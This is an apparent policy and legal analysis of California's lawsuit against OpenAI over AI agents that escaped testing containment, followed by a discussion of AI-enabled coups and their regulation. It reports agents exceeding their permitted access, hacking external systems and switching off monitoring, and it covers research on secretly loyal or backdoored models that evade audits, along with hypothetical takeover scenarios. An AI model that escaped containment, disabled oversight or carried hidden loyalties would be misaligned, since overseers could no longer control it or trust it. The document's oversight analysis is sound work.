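Other states acted first. Several attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 4 August, complaining that the company had never confirmed that its isolated environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). Alabama announced a subpoena on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

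Bonta opened a formal investigation in September. His office served a subpoena on 30 September and announced it the next day. Such a subpoena orders a company to produce records or answer questions, but if the company resists, the attorney general must ask a judge to enforce it. The European Commission, by contrast, can fine a model provider for an incomplete answer.

The state alleges that OpenAI replied with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It says the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

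Bonta sued 47 days after serving the subpoena. That is not long for a large company to search its records and remove legally privileged material, and OpenAI may have had legitimate reasons for some of the redactions. But a list of known incidents should not take seven weeks to produce, especially since OpenAI was already reviewing them.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. Bonta described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 known incidents, but International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that the 80 are cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some could be as minor as an agent opening a website it was supposed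 to avoid. The state alleges that in more serious cases, agents got into foreign government databases that held health information and gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. Nobody outside the company can say how many of the incidents were serious without the records that the state is asking for.

Bonta blames a culture at OpenAI that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability." Such a culture is not illegal in itself, but it would help the state explain why the company carried on despite warnings, and a judge could consider it when setting penalties. The best evidence would be internal messages, which the state can demand now that it has sued.

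### Unfair competition

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and the state needs to prove only one of the three. Despite the law's name, the state does not have to show that OpenAI harmed a competitor. A judge decides the claim without a jury, and the state wins if its account is shown to be more likely true than not.

A practice is fraudulent under this law if it is likely to deceive the public. The attorney general does not have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone, or that any customer believed its statements and lost money. He alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its tests were strictly controlled and constantly overseen, when its monitoring had serious gaps. According to Headwaters Wire, he also alleges that the company never built the continuous monitoring that its safety policy called for. OpenAI could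 reply that its statements described goals, or that they were accurate when it made them. The fraud claim seems to be the state's strongest argument, because a judge can compare what the company published with what it did without deciding how safe an AI test ought to be.

A practice is unlawful if it breaks another law, which the state can then enforce through this one. An obvious candidate is California's computer crime law, which forbids knowingly entering someone else's system without permission. It is unclear whether OpenAI "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems if its agents did so without its staff's knowledge, because courts have hardly considered the question. If they decide that it did not, a company would be legally safer the less it knew about its agents, which would be a bad incentive.

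California's courts disagree about what makes a practice unfair. One common approach is to weigh the harm the practice causes against the reasons for it. OpenAI had a good reason to test whether its models could hack, because a developer has to look for dangerous abilities to find them. The state's case is about how OpenAI ran the test, which would have been nearly as useful with better containment.

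### Public nuisance

A public nuisance in California is, roughly, something that harms health or interferes with people's use of their property and affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. The interference must be substantial and unreasonable, meaning the harm outweighs the social value of the conduct. The state must also prove that the defendant's conduct was a substantial cause of the harm.

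Nuisance law now covers much more than smoke and noise. In 2017 a California appeals court largely upheld a ruling against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes despite knowing it was poisonous. But in 2021 a California judge rejected a nuisance case against four opioid makers because the local governments that sued had not shown that misleading marketing led to improper prescriptions.

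Causation should be easier to prove against OpenAI than against the opioid makers. OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack during its own test, with no doctor or patient acting in between. It may be harder to show that the attack affected enough people. Hugging Face is one company, and the other known incidents affected separate victims at different times. Bonta argues that anything relying on a computer or an internet connection could be at risk next time. A judge might accept that argument, or might find it too speculative and say that nuisance law deals with existing conditions.

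OpenAI will presumably argue that the danger has passed. The state can respond with the company's own reports. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. A month later, OpenAI published research that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

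### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He called the company's response extensive and transparent. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), he pointed out that OpenAI had published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards.

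He is right that the problem is wider than OpenAI. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. Four days before Bonta's suit, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under the same law. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they allege, among other things, that an AI agent submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. Since 2004, private plaintiffs, unlike the attorney general, have had to show that an unfair practice cost them money or property, so the nonprofits may lose on that point before a judge considers any company's conduct.

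A defendant can rarely avoid liability by showing that others did the same thing and were not sued. Rivals' behaviour could still help OpenAI argue that it took as much care as anyone in the industry. It could also hurt OpenAI's case, because if every laboratory knew that agents might escape, OpenAI could hardly claim that the attack was unforeseeable.

OpenAI's claim to be open is also partly right. It published far more than Volkswagen did while Volkswagen's engineers were answering regulators' questions, and the state knows about the 80 incidents only because OpenAI reported them. But OpenAI chose what to publish, so Bonta wants records it did not select to check whether the published incidents are typical.

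NPR reports that the lawsuit draws on incidents OpenAI had started to disclose voluntarily. This creates a problem for regulators, because a rival's lawyers could reasonably conclude that publishing less is safer. The state could reduce this effect by asking for lower penalties for incidents that a company reported promptly and in full, and higher ones for incidents it hid. A legal duty to report would work better, since a company would have to disclose incidents whatever its lawyers advised.

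### How much OpenAI might pay

The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. The two named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and the corporation it controls, OpenAI Group. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation by both, the penalty would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

OpenAI took in that much revenue about every ten minutes at the end of 2025. The state would have to prove 11,000 violations by each defendant to collect one day's revenue, about $55 million.

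It might manage that if the judge counts something other than incidents. The law does not define a violation, and California's courts have chosen different units for different cases:

- Customers: in a 1973 case about encyclopedias sold door to door, the state's Supreme Court counted each customer whom the sellers had deceived, and not each separate lie.
- Days: in 2017 an appeals court upheld penalties of $6.8 million against the retailer Overstock for misleading price comparisons, which the trial judge had calculated by the day.
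- Pieces of marketing: in 2022 an appeals court upheld $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over misleading materials about pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each violation.

If a judge found that OpenAI's statements about its testing had misled 100,000 Californian customers, and counted each customer as one violation by each defendant, the maximum penalty would be $500 million. The state would need evidence that this many customers had received the statements, but few people read a safety policy before using a chatbot. The judge must also consider the defendants' wealth and how serious, persistent and wilful the misconduct was. The federal and state constitutions forbid excessive fines. The penalty is therefore very hard to predict, which makes it a weaker deterrent for companies trying to work out what a violation would cost.

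The state also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained through unfair competition and to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, a remedy called disgorgement. The amount could be substantial if the judge links sales to misleading claims about safety, but it would be small if the judge looks only at the tests, which brought in no direct revenue. OpenAI's gain from the tests was whatever it saved by not building better containment and monitoring, plus any time it gained on its rivals, which would be difficult to price.

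The state has not named any executive as a defendant, though it has left room to add up to 100 parties later. Shareholders would bear most of the cost of any penalty on the corporation. A penalty on the Foundation would take money meant for charity, which is awkward for an official whose duties include protecting charities.

### What an injunction could do

According to Engadget, the lawsuit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. Such an injunction could affect OpenAI far more than $400,000 would. Altman and Brockman wrote that September's pause in training had put the company at a competitive disadvantage, although it lasted only from 25 September to 1 October, according to Headwaters Wire's account of the complaint. An order that kept certain tests on hold until OpenAI had proved that its containment worked could last much longer.

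A court can also enforce an injunction against the people in charge. If anyone, including a chief executive, knows about the order and deliberately disobeys it, a judge can fine or jail them for contempt of court. The company would face a further penalty of up to $6,000 for each day of an intentional violation, which is very little money for OpenAI.

How easily a judge could enforce an order against OpenAI depends heavily on its wording. An order to use "adequate safeguards" would be hard to enforce. Compliance would be much easier to check if the order required OpenAI to have an outsider confirm that the test environment is isolated before each hacking test, keep a person watching while the test runs, and report every escape to the attorney general within three days.

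Bonta might not have to wait for a trial, because California judges can grant a preliminary injunction while a case is pending. When a public official asks for one under a statute that provides for injunctions, and shows a reasonable probability of winning, the judge presumes that the potential harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm. OpenAI would probably argue that its competitors could continue testing while it waited.

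### Why the state relied on general law

The cover page of the complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the part of the Civil Code that lets officials act against public nuisances. It does not cite SB 53, California's law on frontier developers. The California Attorney General's Office also sued the successor of the genetic testing company 23andMe, and the cover page of that *Complaint for Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists specific privacy laws beside the general one. The state therefore does not seem to be suing OpenAI directly under SB 53, although it could still use a breach of that law to show that a practice was unlawful.

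Money cannot be the reason, because SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. At that rate, 80 violations could cost $80 million, 200 times the $400,000 under the general law.

A better explanation is that SB 53, which the legislature wrote with catastrophes in mind, does not fit most of what happened, including the break-in at Hugging Face. The law requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but a loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Many of the 80 incidents could fall outside both parts of the definition.

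SB 53 fits the allegation about monitoring better, because it requires large developers to follow their published safety plans. Its penalty clause does not mention injunctions, but the Unfair Competition Law does, so Bonta could in principle use that law to get an injunction against a breach of SB 53.

Bonta had prepared for this by issuing two legal advisories on AI and California law in early 2025, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*. In February 2025, the National Association of Attorneys General published an analysis of how existing state laws apply to AI products, according to The Innovation Attorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*. Congress is also less likely to override general laws than SB 53, since the FRONTIER Act would leave general laws in place.

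The disadvantage is that no company could have looked up in advance what the law required. A judge will have to decide afterwards how well a developer should contain an agent that can hack. OpenAI can fairly complain about that, but it is in a better position than Anthropic was after the unexplained order against Fable, because Bonta has published his accusations and has to prove them in public.

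### The other investigations

Delaware's attorney general has also subpoenaed OpenAI. According to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry covers OpenAI and other developers, and reports of it surfaced the day before Bonta announced his subpoena. Unlike Bonta's lawsuit, the inquiry allows the commission to compare the companies' practices.

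Most of the other state cases concern what ChatGPT tells its users. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* describes a joint demand in June for records about advertising, users' data, and the treatment of children and older people. At least eight states have sued over alleged harm to children and dangerous advice to adults. OpenAI has said it built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it.

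Florida went further than California by suing Altman personally. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the complaint of 1 June names Altman and five OpenAI companies and seeks up to $10,000 per violation. The Innovation Attorney explains that Florida's law can hold officers liable if they directed a deceptive practice or knowingly permitted it. If Florida wins, Altman would have to pay part of the penalty himself instead of leaving it all to shareholders. The state would first have to prove what he knew, which was the main difficulty in the Volkswagen cases.

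### A court compared with a supervisor

A lawsuit can succeed when supervisors have the evidence but don't act on it. At Wells Fargo, serious scrutiny began only when the city of Los Angeles sued the bank, under the same Unfair Competition Law that Bonta is using now. The city's lawyers had no long relationship with the bank to protect.

Lawyers can also question executives under oath, which the European Commission cannot do with a model provider's staff. Much of that testimony may become public, as Zico Kolter's did at the Musk trial. Bank examiners, by contrast, normally have to keep what they learn confidential.

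Bonta is also harder to remove than a federal regulator, because California's voters elect him and neither the governor nor the president can dismiss him. He still faces political pressure, though. The Los Angeles Times cites an August report that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and budget projections in which this money helps turn the state's deficit into a surplus. If Bonta drove either company out of California, he would have to explain that to voters, so it counts in his favour that he sued despite the risk.

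Bonta learned about the danger only after the attack, but a supervisor could have acted in June. An inspector stationed at OpenAI might have read the staff's warning on the 27th and asked why the test was still running. If OpenAI's licence had required a halt after any suspected escape, the inspector could have stopped the test without proving deception, nuisance or harm.

He also depends on records that OpenAI holds. Once a company expects a lawsuit, it must preserve relevant evidence, and a judge can punish it for destroying any. The threat of punishment might not stop a dishonest leader, as the deleted files at Volkswagen showed. A supervisor who collects logs while a test is running has copies before anyone has a reason to delete the originals.

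The lawsuit's most serious weakness is that it could take years. Santa Clara County filed the lead paint case in 2000, and the companies settled it for $305 million in 2019. California sued Johnson & Johnson over its pelvic implants in 2016, won at trial in 2020 and defended most of the penalty on appeal in 2022. If the case against OpenAI moved as fast as the Johnson & Johnson case, a judgment would come in 2030, long after OpenAI had replaced the models that attacked Hugging Face. International Business Times UK notes that no court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

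A settlement could come much sooner and give California some of what it lacks. OpenAI might agree, as Volkswagen did, to a court order that admits an outside monitor. The order could give the monitor the right to watch dangerous tests and report to the judge. Bonta should insist on choosing the monitor and seeing the reports. Even a very good order would bind only OpenAI, and its rivals could keep running the same tests in worse conditions until somebody sued them too.

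## A leader with AI systems loyal to one person

A court can jail a chief executive who defies its orders because police will make the arrest and the company's staff will not fight them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers how advanced AI could make such orders unenforceable against a leader.

One of their hypothetical cases is set in 2030. The American government has merged frontier AI development into a single project and given its head, the fictional Nathan Reeves, broad authority. Reeves gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He fears that Pentagon officials will turn his technology into weapons, so he orders these systems to make every later generation secretly loyal to him. Outside tests don't detect this loyalty, and the armed forces adopt drones, tanks and communication networks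 that share it. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

In another case, the government tries to break up an AI company that has replaced all its employees, and the chief executive orders its robots to build an army of small drones. Reeves at least starts out wanting to prevent a misuse of AI, so a regulator could not rely on motives to recognise such a leader.

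### The checks that would disappear

Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them may refuse an order. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but they are rare in mature democracies, where soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same.

Regulators depend on a similar reluctance among a company's staff. Volkswagen's deception began to collapse when one employee ignored the script he had been given, and whistleblowers prompted the Senate's inquiry into Boeing. AI companies still have employees who might speak up. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* relays an Axios report that several of them worried executives would put profit before safety. An AI system can also refuse an order, but only if its training makes it do so. If a chief executive replaced these employees with AI systems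 trained to obey, the regulator would lose most of its informants and the executive would no longer need anyone's cooperation.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects the companies' own figures on how far AI has replaced employees. About 30,000 AI agents were working at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. Agents led 26 per cent of its AI research that month, up from under 1 per cent in February, with people supervising and approving the results. People still set the broad direction and decide which models to release, so a regulator could still find employees who know about the most important decisions.

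Those employees see very little of the agents' work directly. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, automated monitors flag one or two in every thousand transcripts, or roughly 100,000 a week, and people review about 50 of those. This implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people review about one in every one to two million.

A secret loyalty would remove a different check, buyers' scrutiny of the product. An army can refuse to buy a model that openly obeys its maker's chief executive, but it has to discover a hidden loyalty before it can object. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* (2026) defines a secret loyalty as one that somebody intentionally gives a model, so that it advances a particular actor's interests, without telling its users or auditors. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated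 views before it answered some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended. If so, it was not a secret loyalty by that definition, but it shows that a model can favour its owner's opinions without its users knowing.

Leaders could also keep the strongest models for themselves and understate what those models can do. Nobody outside a company can test a model that only a few executives use, whereas researchers in West Virginia could test Volkswagen's cars because the cars were on sale. If the model were much better at AI research than anything the regulator had, the company could learn to hide loyalties faster than auditors learned to find them. The model could also advise the executives on politics, persuasion and hacking, while their opponents had only weaker systems.

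These dangers reinforce one another. A staff of obedient AI systems could plant secret loyalties in the next generation of models without any human employee finding out, and a secretly loyal model could give its best help only to the person it served.

### Rules that bind the chief executive

Davidson and his co-authors admit that a powerful leader could remove many of their proposed safeguards on the way to seizing power. A regulator could make it much harder to remove them quietly by turning them into licence conditions. Removing one would then be a violation in itself, and the regulator could respond without proving what the leader was planning.

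The most basic safeguard is a set of rules that the developer trains its models to follow. Forethought wants models to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone bypass the company's security or insert a secret loyalty into a model. A regulator could require such rules and test whether models follow them by making forbidden requests, including from the chief executive's account.

But developers also keep versions of their models with few of these restrictions, which employees use for research. Executives might demand unmonitored access to these versions, perhaps arguing that monitoring slows them down or creates legal risks. The regulator could require a second person, from a team the executive does not manage, to approve each use. An inspector could check this by trying to open the model with only an executive's credentials. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* also recommends that controls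 on access to the training process apply to executives.

AI models could replace some of the informants that a regulator loses. Forethought suggests setting up AI systems to alert independent parties when somebody asks for help with a coup. A regulator could test this by sending a fake request and checking whether the alert arrived. The alerts would work against a leader who used ordinary models, but a secretly loyal model presumably would not report the person it served.

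### Logs that somebody else can check

Forethought wants companies to record who uses their models, for what purpose and with how much computing power. A leader who controls the records can edit or delete them, so the regulator should receive copies as the work happens and compare them with measurements from the data centre.

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips. Over 30 days they can supply

100,000 × 24 × 30 = 72 million chip-hours.

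If meters show that the chips were busy the whole time but the logs cover only 68 million chip-hours, 4 million are missing, equivalent to about 5,600 chips running all month on unrecorded work. The gap might be an accounting mistake, but the regulator could find it without reading the company's research and would know what to ask about.

A log can also record that a person approved a decision when they only clicked a button without reviewing it. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring how well people review the work of AI agents. The company, or an outside tester, would plant flaws in that work and count how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. American airport security tests screeners in a similar way, by adding fake images of weapons to their X-ray displays.

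Each company would also have to list the decisions it reserves for people, such as starting a large training run or deploying a model internally. Testers would then secretly submit flawed proposals and measure how often the people responsible reject them. Reviewers who know about the tests may be more careful than usual, so the results would probably overstate how often they catch flawed proposals.

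The speed of the response also matters. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. A regulator could set a maximum for each of these delays and use timestamps to check compliance.

Pistillo and colleagues designed these measures mainly for AI systems that escape human control, but most of them would also make a chief executive's private project harder to hide. Companies now choose what to disclose. In what the paper calls the most extensive independent assessment so far, most of the decisive evidence was redacted, and a planned check on how much computing power went to safety was dropped midway. Officials with a right to inspect could finish that check.

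### Several parties with access

Forethought would give other parties access to the strongest models so that a few people can't monopolise them. Who gets access would depend on how dangerous the capability is. Tools for political strategy could usually go to the public, while hacking tools would go first to the people who secure important systems. Several government bodies would oversee military research. Auditors and a broad group of employees could use the models that do AI research.

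A regulator could set a deadline for part of this, such as requiring the developer to give approved evaluators access to a model within a week of its first internal use. Usage logs would show when internal use began, and a digital fingerprint of the model's files would show whether the evaluators had received the version used internally.

Wider access makes theft and misuse more likely. A model that can design weapons is dangerous in the hands of a careless auditor as well as an ambitious executive. The evaluators could reduce the risk, but not remove it, by using such a model on the company's own computers, with their activity logged too.

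### What tests for secret loyalties can find

No test yet comes close to certifying that a model is free of secret loyalties. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, gave small, openly available models a hidden loyalty to one politician. In conversations that met certain conditions, the models encouraged users to take extreme and harmful actions on the politician's behalf about 70 per cent of the time. In other conversations, they behaved like ordinary assistants.

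Auditors who did not know whom the models were loyal to never detected the loyalty using five standard ways of questioning the models from outside. When auditors knew the politician's name, the most successful technique worked 17 per cent of the time on one model, and most others did worse. Each result is based on only 30 attempts, so a technique that never worked could still have a true success rate of nearly 10 per cent.

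The auditing also produced false alarms. An automated auditor that knew both the politician and the conditions flagged loyal-looking behaviour in 40 per cent of conversations with the smallest model, but in 70 per cent of conversations with the original model, which had no planted loyalty. A regulator would have to repeat its tests with other people's names before accusing anyone.

Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate how worrying samples looked. Of three diluted mixtures, the one with the most planted examples had seven samples with the highest rating, and five of them were planted. The mixture with the fewest had three, and one was planted. These numbers are tiny, and Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker might evade such checks. Even so, one suspicious sample would give an inspector a reason to look further.

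Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of hidden behaviours in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties and milder faults such as flattery, and trained them not to confess. An automated investigator could question each model at length and then make ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of investigations, and in 58 per cent with the best extra tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied prompts.

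Those rates cover all 14 behaviours, so they do not measure how often the investigator would find a loyalty. The investigator also ran on a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might do better. But the best tool's advantage largely disappeared on the models the researchers had made hardest to audit. Tools for examining a model's internal workings helped the investigator with some models and hindered it with others.

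Access to a model's internals and training data can still be very valuable. In a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, four teams looked for a hidden objective in a model. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data found it, and the one that could only talk to the model did not. Forethought proposes also giving auditors the training code and its change history. METR's staff at Anthropic have less access than this.

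A regulator worried about a company's own leaders has an advantage over the auditors in these experiments because it can guess whom a loyalty would serve. Testing five executives' names in 50 kinds of situation, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 5,000 conversations, which an automated auditor could manage. But Lamerton and Roger's auditors usually failed even when they knew the name, because they did not know what would trigger the loyalty. Finding no loyalty is therefore weak evidence that none exists, and the regulator should trust controls over who can alter a model during training more than these tests.

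A regulator can test a developer's defences directly. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) proposes exercises in which specialists from intelligence agencies try to break into a developer's systems and private security firms try to corrupt its models. The developer would fail if its defences did not detect the attempt. A regulator could require such an exercise every year and include a team with an executive's level of access. It would have to ensure that any corrupted model stayed within the exercise.

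### Computing power as a means of enforcement

A leader who expects to take over the government will not fear a fine, but will still need chips, which are hard to make and easy to count. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes letting a company accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if it submits to oversight, including reports on how it uses them and audits of its data centres. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas every type of nuclear equipment under international supply controls has at least six manufacturers. A government could therefore supervise a few suppliers to make sure they don't sell to a company that refuses oversight.

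Denying new chips to a developer that broke the rules would work like the cap on Wells Fargo's growth. The developer would fall behind as its rivals bought better chips, but it could keep using the ones it had. If those were already enough for the leader's plan, the denial would come too late to stop it.

Licences that the chip checks could also stop existing computers. The regulator would issue a digitally signed permission for a particular chip to do a certain amount of work. The chip would verify the signature, count down as it worked, and stop when the permission ran out, so the company would have to ask for a new one. In a 2024 paper, the researcher James Petrie argued that some existing chips could support a basic version within about a year through an update to their built-in software. He conceded that a company with physical control of the chips could attack this version, though attacking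 thousands of them reliably might be difficult and expensive.

Neither system is ready to restrain an American developer. Conditional access needs new law more than new technology. American export controls restrict which countries can buy the best chips, but they do not stop a company in California from buying them for use in the United States. Belfield expected the wider set of national and international institutions in his paper to take years or decades to build. Chip-checked licences also need manufacturers to cooperate, and in 2025 Nvidia publicly opposed building remote shut-off controls into its chips, saying they would be a gift to hackers. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to object, because foreign customers might not buy chips that the US government could switch off.

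Both systems also depend on frontier AI continuing to need huge concentrations of chips. If developers learn to train equally capable models with far fewer chips, or across many small sites, an ambitious leader could stay below the regulator's threshold.

Chip licensing would give the licensing agency enormous power. With 30-day licences, it could shut down any developer within a month by not renewing. One-day licences would work faster against a coup, but a fault at the agency could halt AI systems at hospitals and banks overnight. Anyone who stole the agency's signing key could license their own chips indefinitely. A politician who controlled the agency could refuse licences to every developer except a friendly one, creating the monopoly that the licences were meant to prevent.

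### Is the threat too speculative?

The simplest objection is that nothing like the Reeves case has happened and that today's AI could not bring it about. Forethought says all three dangers it describes require AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025, and the first two also require governments or armies to use AI widely. Banerjee and Aarne wrote in 2026 that models still lacked the intelligence, independence and awareness of their situation to scheme on someone's behalf.

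Some of the components already exist, though. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, the position paper behind the research agenda, points out that people can already train simple secret loyalties into openly available models. Pistillo and colleagues take the companies' statements to mean that AI agents could develop their own successors without human direction in 2027 or 2028. Companies have an interest in sounding close to a breakthrough, so those dates may be too early. But a legislature could easily take two years to pass a law, and the regulator would then have to hire staff and learn the work.

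The uncertainty matters less for safeguards that are useful anyway. Independent logs would have helped officials investigate OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, and planted flaws would show whether human reviewers catch ordinary mistakes. Restricting executives' access to unmonitored models is also a small burden compared with the harm it might prevent. Chip-checked licences, however, are expensive and dangerous in themselves, so governments could reasonably fund research on them now and wait for stronger evidence before requiring them.

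### When the government is the danger

A head of state already has an army, a police force and a legal claim to obedience. Forethought names heads of state and military officials alongside AI executives as the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup. A president could insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, and in a crisis few officials might be willing to delay deployment by arguing about how the robots should handle illegal orders. The president could also replace civil servants, who might refuse orders or leak information, with AI systems that would do neither.

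A government that took over AI development in the name of safety could make matters worse. Forethought warns that only the single remaining project would have the expertise to check its models, and its tools for checking them might share the same secret loyalty. Without competitors, the project would also have less reason to share its best systems. Centralisation would end the race between companies and might make models harder to steal, but Forethought would avoid it unless other risks made it necessary.

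Ordinary regulation can create a milder form of the same problem. Officials might use a fitness test to remove a chief executive who had criticised the president, then indicate whom they would like as a replacement. They could also choose inspectors for their loyalty and have them copy a company's most powerful model for the government's private use. Even without the formal power to appoint executives, a government can try to influence who runs a company. In August 2025 President Trump publicly called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign, although Tan kept his job.

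The law can limit what a captured regulator could do. It could let the regulator reject an unfit executive but not propose a successor. It could let inspectors read a developer's records and experiment on a copy of a model inside the developer's data centre, but not alter the working version or take the copy away. The company could log what the inspectors did and send the logs to a court or a legislative committee, so that officials would face the same scrutiny as executives.

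### Dividing the powers

Forethought more broadly proposes splitting oversight among executive agencies, the legislature, the courts and, ideally, allied countries. How well this works depends on how many of them must agree. Suppose five officials hold the keys to a chip-licensing system, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of serving a would-be ruler. The would-be ruler might want the officials to shut down an honest company or protect a dangerous one.

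| Keys needed to shut a company down | Chance that disloyal officials can shut down an honest company | Chance that they can protect a dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| The only key, held by one official | 20% | 20% |
| Any three of five | 6% | 6% |
| All five | 0.03% | 67% |

A majority rule reduces both dangers. Requiring unanimity almost eliminates wrongful shutdowns, but lets a single disloyal official protect a dangerous company. The benefits depend on the officials being independent. If one person appoints all five and can dismiss them, they may all change sides together, and the risk could return to 20 per cent or more.

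Dividing the keys between American agencies would therefore achieve little while the president can dismiss most of their heads. The Federal Reserve is an exception, but its expertise is in banking. Congress would be a better second party, at least when the president's opponents control it, as they will from January 2027. Forethought wants representatives of all the major political parties to receive information about what the most advanced models can do. This has little downside, because several people can hold the same information without getting in one another's way. Pistillo and colleagues would instead have companies report to a federal centre for AI standards or disclose the information in the public reports that state and federal laws call for. Confidential reports that went only to the centre would leave Congress dependent on the administration for the facts.

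Judges are well placed to stop an official who abuses licensing powers, since they can demand reasons. They are much less useful when the official protects a favoured company by doing nothing, because American courts rarely order an agency to enforce the law. State attorneys general could do some of that enforcement if Congress let them see the inspection records and ask a court to suspend a licence. State voters elect most of them, so a president could not replace them all.

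Other countries are harder for a president to control, but they have less access to the AI systems. The European Commission's evaluators could notice something that American officials had missed or ignored, but probably not in a model that an American leader kept for private use. The Netherlands makes the most advanced chip-making machines and Taiwan makes most of the best chips, so they could in theory refuse new supplies. But both rely on the United States for their defence, and a refusal would not affect chips already in American data centres. Washington is also unlikely to give a foreign government a key that could switch those chips off.

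Dividing authority among Congress, courts, states and federal agencies should make it considerably harder for officials to favour one company or install an ally at another. It offers much less protection once a president has armed AI systems that obey only the president, because a court still needs somebody to carry out its orders. To guard against that danger, Forethought proposes that the armed forces buy AI from several independent developers and divide command so that no one person could direct enough systems to stage a coup. Each weapon would also have an off-switch that worked even if its AI did not cooperate.
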